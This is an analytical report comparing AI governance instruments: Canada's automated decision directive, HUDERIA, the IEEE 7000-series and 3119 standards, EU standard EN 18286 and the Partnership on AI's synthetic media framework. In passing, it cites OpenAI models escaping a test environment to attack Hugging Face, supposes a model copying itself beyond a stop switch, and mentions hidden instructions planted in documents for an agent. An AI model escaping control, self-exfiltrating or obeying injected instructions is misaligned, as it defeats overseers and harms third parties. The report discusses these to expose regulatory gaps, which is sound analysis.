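The directive also has gaps that better compliance would not close. It covers about 97 institutions, but the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* notes that the law exempts the Canada Revenue Agency. This tax authority is among the institutions most likely to affect many people through automated decisions.

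### From the Turing proposal to HUDERIA

The link between source text and adopted text is much clearer at the Council of Europe. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, wrote a proposal for the Council's committee on AI. David Leslie and colleagues published it in 2022 as *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI Systems*. The committee adopted a shorter methodology, HUDERIA, in November 2024.

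| Turing proposal, 2022 | HUDERIA, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Preliminary risk analysis, with detailed questions | Kept, but without the detailed questions |
| Engagement with affected people | Kept, where appropriate |
| Impact assessment | Kept |
| Assurance case | Dropped; the last part is a plan to reduce the risks |

In the Turing proposal, HUDERIA was the name of the impact assessment alone. The committee used it for the whole method.

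The assurance case was the most demanding part. It requires a developer to state a goal, such as "this system does not discriminate against disabled applicants", and support it with a chain of arguments and evidence that someone else can check. A plan to reduce risks is easier to write because the developer only has to record what it intends to do, not show that the measures worked.

The committee had reasons to shorten the text. The proposal ran to hundreds of pages, and governments with very different legal systems had to agree on the result. The committee planned to put practical tools and templates in a separate document, the HUDERIA model. But a small ministry needs those tools. With only a general method, it is in much the same position as a British purchasing officer with a list of hard questions.

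All of HUDERIA is optional. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, whose definition of AI comes from the OECD, obliges its parties to identify, assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets them choose how. A state can therefore ratify the treaty and never use HUDERIA, or adapt only the parts it wants.

It is unclear whether any state routinely uses HUDERIA in 2026. HUDERIA has much less force than the Canadian directive and is used much less, though it is far easier to prove that it came from a forum's text.

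### Harm that no single decision causes

Canada's directive covers administrative decisions, which are official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. If a department gives an AI agent access to its network to find and repair security flaws, the agent could shut down a service or break into another organisation's computers. But because the agent makes no decisions about clients, the department does not have to assess it under the directive. Departments may follow the directive voluntarily in such cases, and other rules on security and privacy still apply.

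Two further exclusions matter for advanced AI. The directive does not cover systems in test environments, such as the one OpenAI's models broke out of before attacking Hugging Face. It also exempts national security systems, although the government urges departments to comply as far as they safely can.

The assessment would cover an agent that handles benefit claims, and some of its questions would help, such as those about the risk that someone will exploit the system, whether the algorithm keeps learning, and whether an audit trail exists. But its scoring suits ordinary benefit systems better than systems that could cause rare disasters. A system that received the maximum for both its impact and its type of decision would have 60 of 169 points, or 36%. With no other points, it would reach only level II and could act without a person's approval. In practice a dangerous system would probably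 score points in other areas, but sensitive data can add almost as many points as the type of decision and the impact together.

The instructions make the problem worse. Officials who do not know the answer to a question are told to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for safeguards, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but it makes a system look safer when officials do not know its risks. A department that rents a general-purpose model probably lacks a lot of information about it, including how the developer trained it and what it can do outside the department's task.

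*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission from the AI safety group AIGS Canada, argued that the directive had critical gaps on advanced systems. The group asked for continuous monitoring, scenario planning and compulsory safety cases, with safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is an assurance case about safety, the kind of document that the Council of Europe had just left out of HUDERIA. Full safety cases would be excessive for a program that sorts benefit claims. They make more sense for an agent that can change government networks, but the directive would first have to cover such an agent.

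HUDERIA can cover harms that the Canadian questions would miss, because it includes democracy and the rule of law as well as individual rights. An assessor could record the risk that a system will flood an election campaign with false stories, even though nobody has received an adverse decision. They could also treat a cyberattack on hospitals as a threat to the right to life.

An assessor who already suspects a catastrophic risk could use HUDERIA to set it out, but one who doesn't would probably miss it. HUDERIA starts from the setting in which people will use a system, and a general-purpose model has thousands. It contains no test of whether a model can help with a weapon or evade its operators, and no result that would oblige a developer to stop. The treaty also exempts national security and most research and development.

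## IEEE ethics standards and what regulators took from them

IEEE's ethics standards are mainly for the engineers who design AI systems, whereas Canada's impact assessment is for officials who automate decisions. The standards grew out of a broad statement of principles, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). IEEE launched a Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems in April 2016, and the initiative's committees released a first version of the statement for public comment on 13 December. According to IEEE, several hundred people from six continents took part, from universities, industry, civil society and government. By March 2019, IEEE (2019) was listing a First Edition among its main AI initiatives.

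The initiative could recommend standards, but only the IEEE Standards Association can create them, according to Standards University, IEEE's education site. The first recommendations became projects on ethical design (IEEE 7000), transparency (7001) and data privacy (7002), and one on algorithmic bias (7003) followed in early 2017. IEEE calls *Ethically Aligned Design* an "inspiration" for the series, but separate working groups of volunteers wrote the clauses. IEEE 7000 took five years and IEEE 7003 took seven.

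### How IEEE 7000 turns a value into a product requirement

IEEE approved IEEE 7000 in June 2021. The standard covers product development from first idea to design and applies to any system, with or without AI. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) is an insider's account, since Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group.

A company begins by describing where and how people will use the system. The project team and a broad group of stakeholders then discuss three questions, each based on a school of moral philosophy:

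- Utilitarianism: what good and harm would the system do if many people used it?
- Virtue ethics: how would it affect people's character in the long run?
- Duty ethics: which of the team's own principles are at stake, and important enough to preserve in society?

In three case studies, participants named an average of 16 to 19 values each. The team groups the answers under core values and draws on law and philosophy to fill any gaps. Managers and stakeholder representatives rank the core values, and the team turns them into requirements.

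Suppose a company is designing a voice assistant, and future users worry about their privacy. One requirement could pass through the process like this:

1. Core value: privacy.
2. Value quality, a more specific part of the core value: informed consent.
3. Ethical value requirement: users can consent easily, with information that is instantly accessible and that a layperson can understand.
4. Threshold: nine in ten trial users can correctly explain what the assistant records.
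5. Threat: the assistant starts recording before the user has heard the explanation.
6. Control: the microphone sends no data until the user has agreed.

Spiekermann and Winkler give the first three steps as an example, and the other three are invented to complete it. The company numbers the steps and keeps them in a Value Register, so an engineer who wants to remove the microphone setting a year later can look up why it exists. Some requirements have nothing to do with software. For example, a shop whose app lets customers call for help has to employ enough staff to answer.

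The register shows that a company followed the process, but not that it chose the right values. Students in Vienna studied a system that tracks older customers inside a fashion shop. Those who had first read a list of ethical principles thought privacy was the main issue, while others, who had visited the shop and talked to customers, put helpfulness first. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that teams should not start from ready-made lists. That conclusion is odd, given that the standard grew out of a statement of principles. It also suits a company that sells tracking systems, because it could move privacy down the ranking of values. The standard partly guards against this by requiring the ranking to take account of existing ethical guidelines and the law, which should move privacy back up.

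Spiekermann and Winkler report that the method finds ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. The figure comes from a working paper that Spiekermann co-wrote, and a longer list of potential harms does not prove that the finished product causes fewer. Companies also have to start using the method early. At a telemedicine company that had already settled its business purpose, managers were reluctant to change course.

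### How IEEE 7001 grades transparency

IEEE 7001 concerns what people can find out about an autonomous system. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft they helped to write. It has separate scales, from 0 to 5, for five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Two of the scales, shortened and applied to robots, look like this:

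| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
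| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The designer chooses a level for each audience according to the risk. For a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner, Winfield and colleagues choose level 2 for users and level 3 for investigators, because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. They also see value in making the designer justify not choosing a higher level.

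The minimum for compliance is very low. A system needs only level 1 for one audience, so a robot with a manual and no recording device would comply. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading and say a company should state the system's level for each audience.

### What IEEE 7003 requires on bias

IEEE 7003 came out in January 2025, according to Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*. It gives companies criteria for choosing the data they use to check a system for bias. They also have to state which uses they designed and tested the system for, and help users avoid misreading its results, for instance by mistaking correlation for causation (IEEE, 2024). An earlier draft also dealt with proxies, such as a postcode that reveals ethnicity, and with human supervisors who trust a system too readily.

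The company records its findings in a bias profile. The IEEE working group distinguishes harmful bias from "productive" bias, which a designer introduces on purpose. For example, a hospital system should be biased towards the sickest patients. The distinction is sensible, but a company may be tempted to call a bias productive because it is profitable.

The standard's stated aim became more modest. AI Standards Hub's *Algorithmic Bias Considerations* says the 2017 project was meant to help users "certify" how they had worked to eliminate negative bias. IEEE's summary of the final text mentions only helping users address bias. The more modest aim is less useful to a regulator who needs proof, although a bias profile would provide some.

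### The European Commission's review of eight IEEE documents

In January 2023 researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, assessed how well eight IEEE documents could support the proposed AI Act. Most of the documents were drafts or not public, and IEEE supplied them for the review. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) explain in *AI Watch* that two experts assessed each document separately with a common questionnaire, then met to agree on scores. A score of 1 meant that a document fully covered one of the Act's requirements in the right amount of detail. Other experts then compared the most relevant documents with those of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies.

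| IEEE document | Risk management | Data | Transparency | Record-keeping | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7000, ethical design | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.33 | – | – |
| 7001, transparency (draft) | – | – | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 7003, bias (draft) | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.25 | – | 0.19 |
| 7010, human well-being | 0.38 | – | – | – | – |
| 2841, evaluation of deep learning | 0.20 | – | – | – | – |
| Certification: accountability | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
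| Certification: transparency | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Certification: bias | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A dash means the experts gave no score because the document hardly touched the requirement. They also scored accuracy and quality management, and no document got more than 0.50 on either. The numbers are rough judgements, and Soler Garrido and colleagues warn readers not to rely on them alone.

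IEEE 7001 met the Act's requirements much better on record-keeping than on transparency, its own subject. The draft covered only some of the items that the Act requires in a system's instructions for use. But its logs for accident investigators were close to what the Act needed, and the researchers had found few other standards on logging the decisions and internal states of AI systems. On human oversight, they valued the training material that IEEE 7001 would give users, including a chance to rehearse working with the system.

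They considered IEEE 7003, on algorithmic bias, a priority even though it was unfinished, because bias affects nearly all of the Act's requirements and the comparable ISO/IEC specification was little more than an outline.

Their main objection to IEEE 7001 was that developers might be unable to reach its highest levels. Methods for explaining an AI system's decisions were immature, and some produced explanations that might not reflect how the system had decided. The researchers preferred proven measures such as good documentation and clear displays of how confident the system is. Winfield and colleagues had deliberately set the higher levels beyond current practice to challenge designers. That works in a voluntary standard, where a company can choose a lower level, but a legal requirement has to be achievable.

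IEEE 7000 mostly covers design, but the Act requires companies to manage risks throughout a system's life, including after sale. The standard also leaves the choice of values mostly to the company, so a company could follow every step and still neglect a fundamental right that the Act protects.

The three sets of certification criteria came from an IEEE programme that assesses AI products and the organisations behind them. The experts found about half of the accountability criteria repetitive, too abstract or not directly applicable to the Act. The transparency criteria used words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", which left a lot to the assessor's judgement. IEEE has since built the criteria into a scheme called CertifAIEd. It starts with an analysis of a product's benefits and harms, which determines the criteria that apply. Assessors can recommend improvements instead of only passing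 or failing the product. Soler Garrido and colleagues had not reviewed the new scheme, but thought some of the criteria could eventually help to check compliance with the Act.

### What was taken up, and why ISO and IEC have an advantage

ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 as an international standard in November 2022, using a fast-track procedure under a cooperation agreement between ISO and IEEE (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022). The international version reproduces the IEEE document, including its list of participants, so it avoided the cuts that governments made when they adopted other forums' texts. Denmark's standards body issued it as a national standard the same month (Dansk Standard, 2022).

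Neither step gave IEEE 7000 legal force, though international adoption made it easier to cite. The standard includes a warning that following it does not amount to compliance with any regulation, and the Estonian standards body's entry for the ISO/IEC/IEEE version lists no directives or regulations linked to it. A government can cite a published standard in an official text, perhaps as one accepted way to meet a legal duty, but the standard becomes a requirement only when a law, an internal policy or a contract makes it one.

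Soler Garrido and colleagues recommended that European standards bodies draw on IEEE 7003 for bias and IEEE 7001 for logging when writing standards for the AI Act. They suggested putting both into a trustworthiness standard planned by JTC 21, the European standards committee on AI. A follow-up, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, May 2023), again pointed the committee to existing standards that could fill gaps in its plans. These were only recommendations, and because JTC 21's working drafts are confidential, outsiders would have difficulty tracing any IEEE wording in its texts on bias and logging.

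The argument for using IEEE 7003 had also weakened by the time the standard was ready, because IEEE no longer had a head start. ISO/IEC (2024) had already published its specification on unwanted bias, which had been only an outline when the Commission's researchers saw it.

ISO and IEC texts also have an easier route into European standards than IEEE texts do. CEN cooperates with ISO under the Vienna Agreement, and CENELEC with IEC under the Frankfurt Agreement. These agreements let the organisations plan work together and vote on the same text in parallel. Many national bodies, such as Germany's DIN, belong to both the international and European organisations, so they have already had a say in an international text when it reaches Europe. An IEEE text comes from volunteers outside that system. In 2023 Soler Garrido and colleagues identified only looser links between IEEE and the European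 bodies, such as workshop agreements, though they thought closer arrangements were possible.

IEEE's most practical route into European law is therefore through ISO and IEC, as with IEEE 7000. But the Commission can reject even a text from these favoured organisations, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management.

### IEEE 3119, a standard for buying AI

Governments can also apply a standard when they buy technology, without waiting for a legislature or a European committee. IEEE 3119, published on 23 May 2025, covers the purchase of AI and automated decision systems (IEEE, 2025). Like the 7000 series, it is based on *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement* argues that traditional government purchasing no longer suits such technology. Waters and Miller argue for a global purchasing standard and are particularly concerned about automated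 decisions that leave citizens without a remedy. Gisele Waters also belonged to the IEEE 7000 working group.

The standard takes buyers through five steps, according to IEEE:

1. Define the problem.
2. Prepare the tender.
3. Evaluate the vendor and its product.
4. Negotiate the contract.
5. Monitor the contract.

It supplements the usual purchasing tasks with methods for identifying, ranking and reducing risks. This could help with the weakness that Sanchez-Graells found in the World Economic Forum's guidelines, which raised hard questions without giving officials a way to settle them.

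With its extra detail, IEEE 3119 is 177 pages long. It costs $172 before tax, whereas IEEE 7003 is free. The price is trivial for a large ministry, and even a small agency would probably find the staff time a bigger obstacle.

Like IEEE 7000, IEEE 3119 is voluntary unless a government writes it into an internal policy or a contract.

### General-purpose models and autonomous agents

The first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* had a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The IEEE 7001 working group left such systems out of its standard and expected to update it if necessary.

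Soler Garrido and colleagues noted that IEEE 7000 works best when a company knows where and how people will use its product. A company that builds a hiring tool on a language model could follow the standard without much difficulty, but the model's developer would have to consult people affected by uses as different as tutoring and writing malware.

IEEE 7001 is more useful for autonomous agents. If a benefits agency's AI agent met level 3 for accident investigators, officials could use its log to find out what information it received, what it decided and what it did. A similar log would help to reconstruct an escape like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, if the models could not alter it. Level 4 is less dependable because there are doubts about the explanations that language models generate.

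IEEE's work on fail-safe design (7009) comes closest to dealing with loss of human control. It was intended to provide practical methods and tools for fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous systems, according to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020). A related project, 7009.1, concerns how to intervene when a system behaves abnormally (IEEE, *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)*). Both matter for AI agents, but a switch that reliably stops a robot would not stop a model that had copied itself to someone else's computer.

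These standards are further from measuring whether a system helps with weapons or cyberattacks. The levels in IEEE 7001 describe how much people can learn about a system, not how dangerous it is, so a model that could guide someone through making a virus might score high on transparency.

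## European standards that give a presumption of legal compliance

Standards from CEN and CENELEC can gain legal effect under the EU's AI Act, while IEEE's cannot do so directly. Once the European Commission cites a CEN or CENELEC standard in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard, companies that follow it get a presumption of conformity. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts a company's compliance must then disprove it. Purchasing guidelines and impact assessments give companies less protection.

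EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first standard to complete this route for the AI Act. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026 in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

### From request to citation

The EU has made much of its product law this way since 1985. Legislators set "essential requirements", for example that a toy must not poison a child, and standards bodies supply the technical detail. For the AI Act, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the law). They must report on their progress every six months.

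| Step | EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| Request | The Commission made it in May 2023 and revised it in 2025, after the Act had passed |
| Drafting | The joint committee, JTC 21, had a draft ready in October 2025 |
| Public enquiry and first vote | National standards bodies rejected the draft in January 2026 and sent 1,288 comments |
| Final vote | They approved a revised text in June 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 |
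| Review and citation | The Commission accepted it and cited it on 14 October 2026 |
| Start of the legal duty | 2 December 2027 at the earliest |

Officials review each standard against a checklist that the Commission agreed with the standards bodies. The standard has to be consistent with EU law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain tests that others can reproduce. It should also avoid interpreting the law. An annex matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act, so a company can see which duties the presumption covers.

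Even after the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or any member state can formally object to it. The Commission, which made the original decision to cite the standard, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What a company has to show

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, under which a supplier of high-risk AI systems must have a quality management system. This is a documented set of responsibilities, procedures and records that keeps its products within the law. The clauses described here come from the October 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, which JTC 21 revised after the failed vote. Under that draft, a company that sells a hiring tool would have to do roughly the following:

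1. List the AI systems that its quality system covers and the legal requirements that apply to them.
2. Write a strategy for meeting each requirement.
3. Assign responsibilities and provide competent staff and enough resources.
4. Document how it designs and tests the tool and manages its data.
5. Control what it gets from other companies, such as a language model inside the tool.
6. Monitor the tool after sale, manage changes to it, and report serious incidents.
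7. Review the whole system and correct its faults.

In the second step, the company can meet each technical requirement with a cited harmonised standard, an official specification, another standard or its own solution. In the draft's example, a maker of fall detectors develops its own method from a detailed risk assessment. Most suppliers will have to use one of the other three options at first, because the harmonised standards for the technical requirements do not exist yet.

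Following EN 18286 therefore gives a company a presumption only that it manages quality properly, not that the hiring tool is accurate or fair. A company could keep excellent records of a biased tool, although those records would at least help an authority find the bias.

The legal basis for the presumption is also in some doubt. The revised request, in which the European Commission told the standards bodies what to write, describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, the technical requirements for high-risk systems. Article 17 is outside that range, but the Commission has treated it as a duty that a harmonised standard can cover. The 2026 amendment of the Act also refers to standards that give a presumption for "requirements or obligations", which is broad enough to include Article 17. A court may have to settle the point if an authority challenges a company that relied on EN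 18286.

### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

Some companies wanted Europe to adopt the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but it failed as a basis for Article 17 because of what the European Commission called "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system.

Like ISO's other management standards, ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty, which a company judges against its own objectives. The European draft defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, including damage to people's health and interference with their fundamental rights. Suppose a hiring tool ranks older applicants too low, and its supplier expects few of them to find out. If the supplier thinks mainly about lawsuits and reputation, it could rate the risk as small. Under the European definition, the harm to the applicants counts whether or not they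 complain, and it is more severe if it affects many people or is hard to undo. ISO/IEC 42001 does also require companies to assess the effects of their AI on individuals and society, but it does not oblige them to reach the level of protection that the Act requires.

The standards also differ in what they cover. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI in general, while the Act regulates products and requires each system to comply. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could still sell a tool that breaks the Act. The European draft deals with this by defining quality as meeting legal requirements. It explicitly departs from ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, which includes customers' expectations in its definition of quality. This matters because an employer might be satisfied with a hiring tool that discriminates.

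The European drafters added a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents as the Act defines them, and advice on consulting people whose rights a system could affect. An annex matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so companies that have adopted the international standard can reuse some of their work.

EN 18286 is still a management standard, though. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements should cover a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources, but the draft has a clause on competence and another on resources. These clauses would be hard to leave out because Article 17 places a duty on the company itself.

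### Late standards and a later law

In October 2025, six months after CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, the technical boards that oversee all their committees agreed on exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a final vote.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the measures as temporary and as a balance between speed and inclusiveness. The small group sends each draft back to the working groups "for information and final comments", and anyone can still comment during the enquiry.

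One objection is that a working group that sees an almost finished draft will probably change little, which favours the people who already had the resources to be active. A more troubling problem is that if the final vote is skipped, JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. In the meantime, companies could get a presumption of conformity from a text with faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

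If the national bodies had approved EN 18286 in January 2026, JTC 21 could have published it without a final vote and left the 1,288 comments for later. They rejected it, so the committee had to revise the text and hold that vote. The rejection is the best argument in defence of the shortcut, because it shows that national bodies can still stop a draft they dislike at the enquiry.

Legislators responded to the delay in the standards by postponing the rules. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the Commission first proposed to apply the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were in place. This would have protected companies from duties that nobody had explained, but it would also have given companies that wanted a later start, some of which sat on the drafting committee, a reason to slow the work.

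The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets fixed dates instead. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Besides the standards, another reason for the change was that many member states were late in setting up the authorities that will enforce the Act.

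The regulation both postponed and weakened the duties. All small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified quality management system, which the Act had reserved for the very smallest. The regulation also clarifies a grace period for systems already on sale. For example, a hiring tool that a supplier first sells to private employers in November 2027 can stay on the market without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Some suppliers may hurry to launch before the deadline, though few will want to freeze the design of software they normally update every month.

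The fixed dates put pressure on the remaining drafts. The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) described the standard as the first harmonised one for high-risk AI, so the other nine areas in the Commission's request still had none. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026, but the Commission must then review each one.

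EN 18286 took a year to go from public enquiry to the Official Journal. A draft that entered enquiry in December 2026 and took as long would get there in December 2027, the month the first duties begin. Skipping the final vote could save several months, so the pressure to skip it will grow.

The gaps also affect EN 18286, whose draft took its definitions of risk, harm and fundamental rights from EN 18228, the planned standard on risk management. EN 18228 was still a working draft in October 2025. If JTC 21 changes those definitions, it would have to revise EN 18286, which the Commission has already cited, to keep the two standards consistent.

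As a fallback, the Commission can write "common specifications", official technical rules that also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Private authors and public law

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to argue that having private bodies write these standards is a purely technical matter.

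The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards are part of EU law. An Irish builder had sued a supplier over stone that damaged a building, and the case depended on a European standard for such stone. The court relied partly on the Commission's duty to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail and check the final drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, argued in its complaint to the European Ombudsman that if standards are law, the people who write them should meet the usual legal requirements for openness.

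The Commission accepts that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting, but it calls standardisation itself a private, market-driven activity. It lists several improvements that it says it made after the ruling. For example, it now publishes citations in the legislation series of the Official Journal instead of among its notices. The list also includes a handbook on European standardisation, but the handbook is dated 2015, the year before the ruling.

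In the second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, including some on toy safety, and the Commission had refused because of copyright. The court ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure, since people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

The Commission says the ruling obliges it to disclose standards once it has cited them. Anyone should therefore have been able to request EN 18286 from it since 14 October, even though standards bodies still charge for copies. This helps a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the supplier of a hiring tool promised to do, but it comes too late for a charity that wants to change the text.

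Access to the drafting papers is still in dispute, because the Commission holds that the ruling does not cover them. In her letter of April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. According to the Ombudsman, the Commission had earlier cited data protection and copyright as its reasons for not publishing minutes. Data protection is a fair reason to remove some names, but copyright is a weaker reason because minutes have little commercial value.

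The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announces Anjinho's closing request for more openness. The request is not binding, and the Commission has limited means of acting on it because CEN and CENELEC set their own confidentiality rules. The Commission's strongest option is probably to attach conditions to the grants it gives them for this work.

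ANEC's support for EN 18286 is some evidence against the charge that industry wrote the standard for itself, because ANEC represents consumers in European standardisation and has no vote and no products to sell. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC's experts worked on the standard from the beginning, and presents the result as stronger protection against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. But the notice appeared on the standards bodies' own website, and it does not list which of ANEC's demands the committee refused.

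The standards are voluntary, as supporters also stress, but a small company that chooses its own method has to justify every step, whereas if it follows the standard, it is up to the authority to find fault. Following the standard is easier and will probably become normal practice, so it matters who writes it.

### Fundamental rights in a technical text

More openness would not make it easier to write fundamental rights into a standard. European standards developed around physical products, and engineers can often measure whether a product meets a requirement. The draft of EN 18286 still reflects this in its example of validation, which is a method for measuring nitrogen in water. Nobody can measure discrimination in quite that way, because the law also considers context. A laboratory can calculate that a hiring tool selects 30% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants, but whether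 the gap is unlawful depends on the job, the reason for the gap and the available alternatives.

The Commission's checklist makes the task harder because it requires drafters to leave no room for arbitrary choices but forbids them to interpret the law. Setting a maximum gap of, say, five percentage points would mean interpreting equality law, while setting no figure would leave each supplier to choose one.

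The draft mostly avoids the problem by describing a process. To verify that its safeguards work, a supplier can consult people the system may affect, test it in real conditions, bring in independent experts or ask the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. The draft lists these options in a note, as possibilities, and its annex on consultation is "informative", meaning that a company can comply with the standard without following the annex. A supplier does not have to put a number on the severity of a harm, but it must consider how many people the harm affects, whether they are children and whether the harm can be undone.

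This is probably the most that engineers can properly do. A supplier that honestly followed the advice would find many problems it would otherwise miss, and a court can still rule against a company that complied with the standard. But a less honest supplier can skip the consultation and keep the presumption. Legislators could have prevented this by requiring consultation in the Act, and the Commission could still require it for some systems through common specifications.

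### What the standards leave out about the most capable models

All ten areas in the Commission's request concern high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools. The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the standards now in development do not cover these models, even when they are built into a high-risk system. Developers of the most capable models can rely on a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

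Some of the standards address advanced-AI risks less than their headings suggest. The planned cybersecurity standard covers protecting a high-risk system from attackers, and would not test whether the system can attack a hospital. Risk management starts from a system's intended purpose and the misuse its supplier can reasonably foresee, so the supplier of an agent that handles benefits applications should consider that an applicant might hide instructions in a document. The draft of EN 18286 also counts misuse resulting from interaction with other AI systems, which will be useful as agents increasingly deal with one another. But nothing in this approach would lead the supplier to check whether the underlying model can help someone make a virus.

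It would be unreasonable to expect a small software company to run that test, since the model's developer is much better placed to do it. But the company still has to decide whether the model is safe to build on, and a standard could specify which test results it should request. These requirements would fit naturally in the draft's section on supply chains.

The standards, like the Act's incident rules, would not cover an escape during testing such as the one at OpenAI, because a system has to comply only once the supplier puts it on the market or into service.

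Extending harmonised standards to the most capable models would give authorities firmer criteria, but the process is slow. EN 18286 took more than three years from request to citation, even though quality management had decades of earlier standards to draw on. Tests for dangerous abilities are much newer, and developers revise them with each generation of models. If a standard for these tests took as long, a company could gain a presumption of conformity by passing tests that were already outdated for its latest model.

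## Partnership on AI guidance and the labelling of AI-made media

Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to mark the images, sound, video and text that their AI systems generate. The Partnership on AI had recommended marks for images, sound and video three years earlier, but no paper trail like the one behind EN 18286 links its guidance to the labelling rules. The dates also rule out the Partnership as the source of one of the rules' main duties.

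### Twenty practices and ten launch partners

The Partnership published its voluntary framework, *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), on 27 February 2023. It concerns synthetic media, meaning pictures, video and sound that someone has generated or altered, usually with AI. Most of its 20 practices are for three groups, which can overlap:

- Builders, who make the tools, should give users ways to disclose that content is synthetic, do their best to embed hidden signals in it, and publish a policy on permitted uses.
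- Creators, from studios to hobbyists, should disclose synthetic elements and explain how they obtained consent from the people shown.
- Distributors, such as broadcasters and social media platforms, should label synthetic content when they are confident they have detected it, and act quickly against harmful content. Broadcasters should also make sure that the people shown agreed to its distribution.

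An appendix lists 14 harms to prevent, including fraud, blackmail, election manipulation and sexual images made without consent.

Partnership on AI staff wrote the guidance during 2022 with advice from more than 50 organisations and had the final say on its wording. They deliberately limited policymakers' role. The Partnership compares the guidance to "a constitution, not a set of laws". That comparison is generous, because the Partnership does not audit or certify anyone.

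According to MIT Technology Review (2023), the ten launch partners were Adobe, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, the human rights group WITNESS, and the start-ups Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that voluntary guidelines "rarely work" and that watermarks should be mandatory. Companies outside the pact could also ignore it, including Stability AI, whose image generator anyone could download.

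### What supporters reported about themselves

The only duty the Partnership could enforce was that each supporter write a case study on how it applied the framework. Ten of the eventual 18 supporters had done so by March 2024, and the Partnership added one of its own on elections. Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) analysed these 11 cases for the Partnership in *From Principles to Practices*.

The BBC and CBC made opposite choices about using AI to hide people's identities. The BBC used it to replace the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, with a narrator explaining this at the start and a caption on each altered face. CBC decided against using it to hide a source's identity, partly because it thought audiences did not understand the technology well enough. Both decisions fit the framework, so knowing that an organisation claims to follow it is little help in predicting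 what the organisation will do.

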